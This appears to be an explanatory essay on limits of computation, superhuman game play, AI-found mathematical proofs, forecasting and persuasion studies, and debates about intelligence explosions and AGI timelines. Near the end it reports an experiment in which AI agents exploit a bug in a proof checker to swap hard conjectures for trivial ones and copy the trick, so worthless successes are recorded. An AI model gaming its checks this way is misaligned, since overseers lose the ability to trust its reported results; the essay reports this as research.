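### Problems that are impossible or take too long

Turing showed with a short argument that no machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will loop forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

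This limit applies to machines of any size, and to people too, unless Lucas and Penrose are right that such theorems don't limit minds. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, and many particular programs are easy to predict. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols ever stop when started on a blank tape. There are about 17 trillion such machines, and the slowest to stop takes 47,176,870 steps.

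Other problems have solutions that a computer could find eventually but perhaps not in a reasonable time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data can check a proposed group, since it has only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. Computer scientists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly NP, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which would mean that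 P ≠ NP.

Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is equally hard in general. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which the number of possible routes has almost 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, which is less than 0.01 per cent, and in May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's was the shortest. The whole computation would have taken one computer about 85 years.

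The Swedish case was solvable because real places lie on a map, and this structure let the researchers rule out most routes without examining them. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some cases, but these need not be the cases anyone cares about. A nearly optimal answer is also often good enough. Codes are the main exception, because their designers choose problems that are hard in almost every case. Fortnow asks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) what P = NP would now make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods do not.

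AI systems settled several of the main conjectures about these limits in the autumn of 2026.

| Conjecture | Status in early December 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | If true, no fast method solves every case of the Facebook problem |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Refuted in October | A central hard problem, 3-SAT, is easier than expected for enormous cases |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved in October | For many problems, even approximate answers have a limit if P ≠ NP |
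| VP ≠ VNP | Proved in November | A simple-looking formula, the permanent, has no fast method that uses only addition and multiplication |

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's new method needs roughly 2 to the power n log log n ÷ √(log n), which eventually grows more slowly. However, if we ignore constants and use logarithms to base two, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow expects the method will never beat the programs people already use, and it gives nothing new for planning routes.

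The Unique Games proof makes one limit firmer. Consider the problem of dividing a network's members into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless P = NP. This too is a limit only on guarantees, and a good program may do much better on most real networks.

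The permanent in the table resembles the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a very large square quickly. Anthropic's proof, described in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes more steps than any fixed power of the square's size. The proof does not settle whether P = NP, because ordinary computers can also perform other operations on numbers.

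The school method for multiplying two square grids of numbers takes eight times as long when the grids double in width. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved that the best possible method's time grows as the width to the power 2.25, or about 4.8 times for each doubling. No intelligence could improve on that exponent with ordinary arithmetic, though engineers could still find methods that run faster at practical sizes.

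Researchers disagree about how soon anyone will settle P versus NP. Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine, because nobody has a good way to show that every possible fast method fails. His prediction deserves some caution, since he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs itself within five years. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that nobody knew whether a proof would come the next day or in a year. He had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

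### Games with a ceiling

Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both players play well, and most children learn to play it well enough that a superintelligence could not beat them. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is also a draw with perfect play. They calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. The proof had to examine only about one in five million of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in four decades, so the best human was already close to perfect play.

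In chess, by contrast, the leading program, Stockfish, has a rating of about 3,650 on lists that rank programs, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The two scales match only loosely, because programs rarely play people in serious games. If the ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen would draw about one game in 40 against Stockfish and win none. A version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of its knights.

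Nobody knows the result of perfect play in chess, which has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions. Researchers have solved only positions with up to seven pieces. Most experts expect a draw, and the top programs nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from lopsided ones. If perfect play does lead to a draw, ratings must level off, because even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

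People thought the best chess players were near this ceiling long before they were. In the 1920s the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca proposed a larger board with extra pieces, because he feared that the best players would soon draw every game. Their frequent draws showed only that they were about equally good. This is a reason for doubt whenever the best people in a field seem to have reached its limit.

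A machine can be far better than people at a task and still be far from perfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. He used a strategy that a second program had found by searching for weaknesses in the first.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematical research has no highest score, so the only evidence of a human ceiling was that the best mathematicians had failed to solve certain problems. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).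 Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the steps.

Machines don't always need a proof this long, or more work than people can do, to solve an open problem. The problem of Landau–Siegel zeros, a related question, had been open for decades. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes OpenAI's proof as eight pages long. Bryce Kerr shortened it to six pages and Ben Green of Oxford to five. The mathematician Abhishek Saha asked why, if five pages were enough, everyone had missed the proof for so long. An expert can check such a proof in a few hours, so people were able to follow it even though they had been unable to find it.

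The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the other results came from giving the company's model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the model solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received. That figure does not show the limit of what the model can solve, because the attempts were brief. In October the model proved only a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the full proof followed within seven weeks.

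All this work depended on people. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances using some mathematics that he had not mastered. They made the breakthrough by combining several existing methods, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP combines a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen with diagonalisation, the kind of argument Turing used in his proof about D and H. In May, a model solved the unit distance problem by drawing on several fields, without a new technique, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted.

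The Unique Games proof seems more original. Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson that it refers to a lot of earlier work, often without explaining why that work applies, but that its central part is a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She had expected a more natural one.

A dispute about an earlier proof shows how hard it can be to separate the contributions. When OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had heard rumours of a method he and Alpöge had not yet published, Scientific American reported. OpenAI denies that its model drew on his unpublished work, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

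Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the machines' reliance on it does not mean that the achievement stayed within human limits. The experts had the same literature and, for the older problems, decades more time. Even if people would have found the proofs eventually, as Deutsch would expect, the machines had an advantage in speed and breadth.

This evidence is about proving theorems, however, and mathematicians also want to explain them. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, noted that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that it does not answer "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians may still come to understand the proof, since others have already cut the 17 million lines to 76,000.

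In most sciences, a good argument is not enough to settle a question. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing.

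### Tasks that may not be like chess

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. They accept that AI capability may increase indefinitely but distinguish it from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago because they have better technology rather than better brains. On this view, a system that excels on tests gains power only if people give it access and authority, and people with AI tools become more powerful too.

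In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into three kinds. In chess the limit is computational, and a machine can go far beyond people by calculating more. In writing the limit is intrinsic, since prose can be only so good. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and acquiring it takes trials. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. Mathematics now seems to be like chess, at least when the task is to prove a stated conjecture, but theorem-proving is unusual because it needs no experiments and a computer can check the result.

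Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Their reason for both was that the outcomes are partly random and trained people are already close to the lowest possible error.

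### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the events in some group happen, and nothing anyone could know distinguishes one event from another. The best forecast for each event is 80 per cent, and its average squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 is the lowest possible. If a better-informed forecaster could tell that half of the events had a 95 per cent chance and the other half 65 per cent, the average error would fall to about 0.14. The lowest possible error therefore depends on what it is possible to find out, and nobody has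 measured it for elections or wars.

ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had already passed the median member of the public. From the trend at the time, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, and a 2026 update moved the date to mid-2027.

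Tournament results were similar. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. That summer a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the site's open cup. Some entrants were casual, and eighth place in one contest partly reflects luck.

The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines many separate searches and forecasts. In late 2025 its developers reported that it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, but an average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone. This means the market had not already reached the lowest possible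 error.

In these results, AI matched the best individual forecasters but did not meaningfully outperform them, so the prediction still stood, though the reason behind it looked weaker. Much stronger models have come out since. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their comparison allows people to use tools, so a team that consults an AI system counts as human. In chess, that answer held for only a few years. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines, but programs later became so strong that a human partner added almost nothing.

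### Persuasion

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without it, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people.

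Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing persuasion against self-interest. Participants took a quiz with a bonus for accuracy while a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could also earn money for succeeding. Participants followed Claude's advice 67.5 per cent of the time and people's advice 59.9 per cent of the time. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude and about 8 with people, so Claude reduced participants' chances of a bonus more than people did.

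Other results suggest a ceiling on persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared single political messages by 24 models of different sizes and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. In a meta-analysis of seven studies with 17,422 participants, Lukas Hölbling and colleagues (2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But in a later experiment with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, though the more persuasive versions also made more false statements. Size may therefore have made little difference in the earlier comparison only because those models had not been trained to persuade.

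In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that participants in such experiments usually have little or nothing to lose, so the results show little about whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous or ruinous act. One study they criticise asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. The quiz partly avoids this objection because participants lost money when they were misled, but the sums were small and the participants did not know they were acting against their own interests. The human persuaders were also ordinary online workers, not trained negotiators or fraudsters.

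This reply is better as a defense of the prediction than as evidence for it. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A decisive experiment would compare a current model with professional persuaders, using participants who could lose something that mattered to them. Few ethics committees would approve it. The nearest substitute is probably data on real fraud, which investigators could use to compare how much money victims lose to AI systems and to human criminals.

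## What the range of intelligence implies for forecasts of AI

Programs now beat every chess player, and machines have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. The best people are therefore sometimes far from the limit of what is possible, and many people conclude that AI as a whole will not stop at the human level. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can be intelligent, because intelligence depends on what a system computes and not on its material.
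2. Systems much more intelligent than people are possible.
3. The limits that held back evolution, such as the energy a brain needs and the width of the birth canal, do not apply to engineers.
4. People will keep improving AI, and the methods that bring it to the human level will go on working above it.
5. Therefore AI will probably not stop at or near the human level.

Steps 1 to 3 concern the range of intelligence. If they are true, the human level is not a natural barrier, and the fact that people are at that level is not a reason to expect AI to plateau there. But they do not show that AI will get any further. Airliners have cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour since the 1960s, far below any physical limit, because flying faster costs too much. AI could stall for similar reasons. Step 4 is the claim that it will not stall, and the evidence for that has to come from engineering and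 economics.

The wider the human range, the more likely AI progress is to stall inside it. Suppose progress will stall somewhere in the next twelve tenfold increases in effective compute, with every point equally likely. If the human range covers two of the twelve, the chance of a stall inside it is one in six. If it covers six, the chance is one in two. The idea that AI would quickly pass through the human range therefore depends on that range being narrow, and AI Impacts' evidence suggests it is wide. A stall near the human level might also be likelier than elsewhere, because developers train models on human writing and often grade them against human answers.

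The argument does not imply a date either. Its first three steps were about as plausible in 1965 as they are now. That year, Good thought people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent" machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is not evidence that such a machine is impossible.

### Machines that improve machines

Good's main argument was that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

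The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a more careful argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Suppose people build an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and each AI can build another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The 25th machine in the series would then be more than ten times as intelligent as a person, since 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. Chalmers allowed that disasters or deliberate decisions could stop the series. He also saw that "10 per cent more intelligent" may mean nothing, so his argument does not require a single scale of intelligence. It requires only some capacity that helps a system to create systems with more of it, as long as other useful abilities tend to rise with that capacity.

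Whether such a series speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and their computers stay the same. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. When the first takes a year, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and the whole endless series fits into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

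Physical limits would stop any real process before it completed an endless series. But the example shows why people with similar beliefs about intelligence can expect very different futures, since a factor slightly below two gives an explosion and one slightly above two gives a gradual slowdown.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that the slowdown is more likely. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Thorstad also points to physical limits on hardware and to bottlenecks, since speeding up one part of a process achieves little if another part stays slow. He adds that performance often grows much more slowly than the resources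 behind it. Chess programs, for example, needed exponential gains in speed for steady gains in rating. He concludes that predicting a long period of accelerating growth requires strong evidence.

Genewein and colleagues accept that research in a field eventually becomes harder, but doubt that this has to slow AI research yet. Training 18 times as many people takes years and is expensive, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many copies at the same cost after about 15 months. This argument works for the thinking part of research but not for experiments, because the extra researchers still have to share the same computers to train their test models.

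Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, but a shorter explosion could also matter a great deal. If growth faded out after ten doublings in efficiency, the software would still be about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines a less obvious obstacle, which is that some software improvements help mainly large training runs. For example, a new design might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Past software progress may therefore have depended partly on growth in computing power, in which case it would slow if computing power stayed the same. Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly, because companies probably measure software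 progress every few months, and their training runs change little in size over that time. The answer depends on private data, which Davidson wants the companies to publish.

### How the width of the range enters a forecast

Without an intelligence explosion, a forecast of when AI will reach a given level depends on how much effective compute has to grow to get there and how fast it grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth rate from three trends. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten.

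The number of years AI takes to cross a range is the logarithm of this factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. At tenfold growth, a factor of 100 takes two years, and a factor of 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times as large, takes only six. Yearly growth matters just as much as the width of the range, as the table shows.

| What keeps growing | Growth in a year | Years to cross a factor of 100 | Years to cross a factor of a million |
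|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Algorithms and hardware | 4.5 times | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Algorithms, hardware and spending, rounded down | 10 times | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| The same without rounding, if algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 times | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The last row uses the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. Other estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models released between 2023 and 2025. But it measures the fall in compute needed to match a level of capability that has already been reached, which is easier than reaching a new one.

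Nobody has measured the distance independently, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's earlier scale gives a rough idea of it. The best models took 29 months to rise on that scale from an average person's level to an expert's. At tenfold growth in compute per year, that corresponds to a factor of about 260. This estimate only converts a known time into compute. It might help with a new kind of task, but only if the human range there is about as wide.

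### The comparison with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that became the best-known forecast of its kind. She tried to estimate from biology how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of the time, to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest estimate was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10²⁴ operations over 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Her highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Several estimates based on the size of neural networks lay between them.

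Cotra weighted these estimates and projected how fast computers would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would rise. She estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the date to about 2040. The two ends of her range differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take 17 years to cross at tenfold growth a year, so the biological estimates alone left the date very uncertain.

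Developers have since passed the low end. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, up to 100 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and they used much better algorithms. Algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year for six years, so training with 10²⁶ operations now is equivalent to training with roughly 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations using the algorithms of 2020. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would take two to three years to become twice as efficient. The faster improvement is a large part of why her original date now looks late, although AI has not yet transformed the world in her sense.

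Cotra now bases her forecasts on measurements of AI research rather than on the brain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Why more compute does not simply mean more ability

Anthropic disclosed the training figures in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed most of the progress. Both men still consider compute essential to AI research,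 partly because finding better algorithms takes many experiments.

Kaplan's figures also show that a good measure of one stage of training can be a poor measure of ability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, rewards the model for solving problems and does not affect the pretraining loss. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

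| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores 12 points below o3. These figures show that how developers use their computation matters as well as how much they have, though they do not show that o3 took little computation, since reinforcement learning requires it too. Changes in how developers use computation may explain why progress sped up without a matching jump in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and that the change coincided with the rise of reinforcement learning.

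A single multiplier also makes effective compute look more exact than it is, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the amount of computation used in training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. Using the Transformer was equivalent to having six times as much computation at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much at about 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated a factor of 91 for a training run the size of the one in which the Transformer first appeared, in 2017.

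Finally, ability may not rise in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario in which each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute, so exponential growth in compute gives only steady progress. In another, capability grows in proportion to compute, and therefore exponentially. They think the truth could be anywhere between the two. The relationship may also differ between tasks, since a thousandfold increase in compute can greatly improve a program's chess but barely helps with a brute-force search through every possible text.

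### From AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI might advance from the ability of a typical person to superintelligence, which by their definition outperforms tens of thousands of experts. Developers could follow several of these routes at once.

The most predictable route to more capable AI is scale, because researchers can extrapolate past trends. Scale could mean larger models trained on more data, or more copies of a model. Researchers cite one estimate that the number of AI systems running could grow 25-fold a year. Millions of copies working at great speed might be more capable than a person, even if no single copy were.

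Another route is a change of method, such as replacing the Transformer or finding a way for models to keep learning after release. Such changes are nearly impossible to forecast, because anyone who could describe a breakthrough in detail would already have made it.

AI systems could also form organisations. The staff of a research institute solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and AI systems could share information much faster than they can. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because one person can speak to only a few others, but an AI in that position could communicate with every worker directly. It is unclear how much identical copies of an AI system would gain from working together, since human groups benefit partly from their members' different skills.

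The last route is self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues compare with three ways in which people became more capable. AI systems could redesign their own code, much as evolution changed human genes. They could produce knowledge and data for their successors to learn from, as people do with books. They could also specialise and reinvest the resources this saves, as people did by dividing labour. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm for his food, even with every relevant book.

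Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles and something that might overcome each.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| High-quality data runs out | Data from simulations, and from models' own improved answers |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, which present AI may help to find |
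| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Models cannot form concepts that people have not already formed | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | Tests that AI systems create and grade |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Competition between companies and countries |

Most of these obstacles could stop AI at any level, but the problem of new concepts could stop it near the human level in particular. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suspects that models trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but cannot go beyond them. He and his colleagues think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. The proof of the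 Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against Lerchner's suspicion, since its central construction surprised an expert who had worked on the problem for years. But a mathematician can invent a construction without observing anything, whereas new concepts in physics usually have to pass experimental tests, which take time however fast the theorist thinks.

Grading could also become a problem near the human level, since people can easily check work only up to roughly their own ability. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Davide Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, and the system recorded worthless successes. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers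 and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If developers use such scores to train the next model, it may get better at fooling the checker instead of at mathematics.

Genewein and colleagues do not give a date because the obstacles are real but their sizes are unknown. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at the human level if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones. That seems reasonable, but like step 4 of the original argument, it relies on computing power continuing to grow.

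### Why dates for human-level AI differ

Some disagreements about when AGI will arrive are disagreements about how to define it. Suppose AI matches a typical person at nine of ten abilities in 2024 and at the last one in 2032. Someone who defines AGI as matching people at most abilities will date it to 2024, and someone who requires all ten will date it to 2032. They differ by eight years without disagreeing about what any system can do. If AI matched people at all ten abilities at about the same time, the two dates would nearly coincide.

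Patel once asked the mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be just another benchmark, and in the 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right. It is fair to assume that a person who can solve such problems could do almost any intellectual work, but people had wrongly assumed the same of machines.

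By July 2026 the economist Noah Smith considered AGI or superintelligence "certainly here", while ARC Prize still denied that any system was AGI. People who compare forecast dates are also often talking about different milestones, as thezvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One is an AI that can fully automate AI research, and a more demanding one is an AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer.

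Uneven abilities also affect the time between AGI and superintelligence. When AI matches people at its weakest ability, it will already be far ahead at the others. In the example, nine abilities would have had eight years to improve before the last caught up in 2032. If AGI requires matching people at every ability, it would therefore come late, and superintelligence might follow soon after. A looser definition would put AGI earlier and make the gap longer. A forecast of the gap means little unless it defines both terms.

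### The disagreement in late 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it is now expected by 2030. Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table combines the essay with the interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

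| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
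| Erdil | An explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

None of the three relies on the human level being a barrier. They differ on how far AI is from the level of the best human researchers and whether better software alone could take it well beyond that level.

Patel assumes that the remaining distance is short because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models already excel. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and care less about why. A system that keeps trying ideas and connecting neighbouring fields could therefore make great progress without new theory. For example, Patel reports a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since they already had most of its parts. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there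 is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that models solved one of mathematics' most famous problems without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less.

Progress in AI research may be slower than in mathematics, however, because ideas are harder to check. A computer can check a proof on its own, but researchers often learn whether an idea improves a large model only by training one, which takes time and many chips. Small trials can mislead because an idea's advantage may grow with model size, as the Transformer's did.

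Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. AI systems would have to use these resources so much better that progress continued through many orders of magnitude before stalling. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak and, in the interview, put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 20 per cent over the following three years. Erdil nonetheless expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

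The best evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. It spent three months inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Patel, METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this guess.

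Other figures are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This does not mean eight times as much progress, and the company says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the opposing case, in which the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

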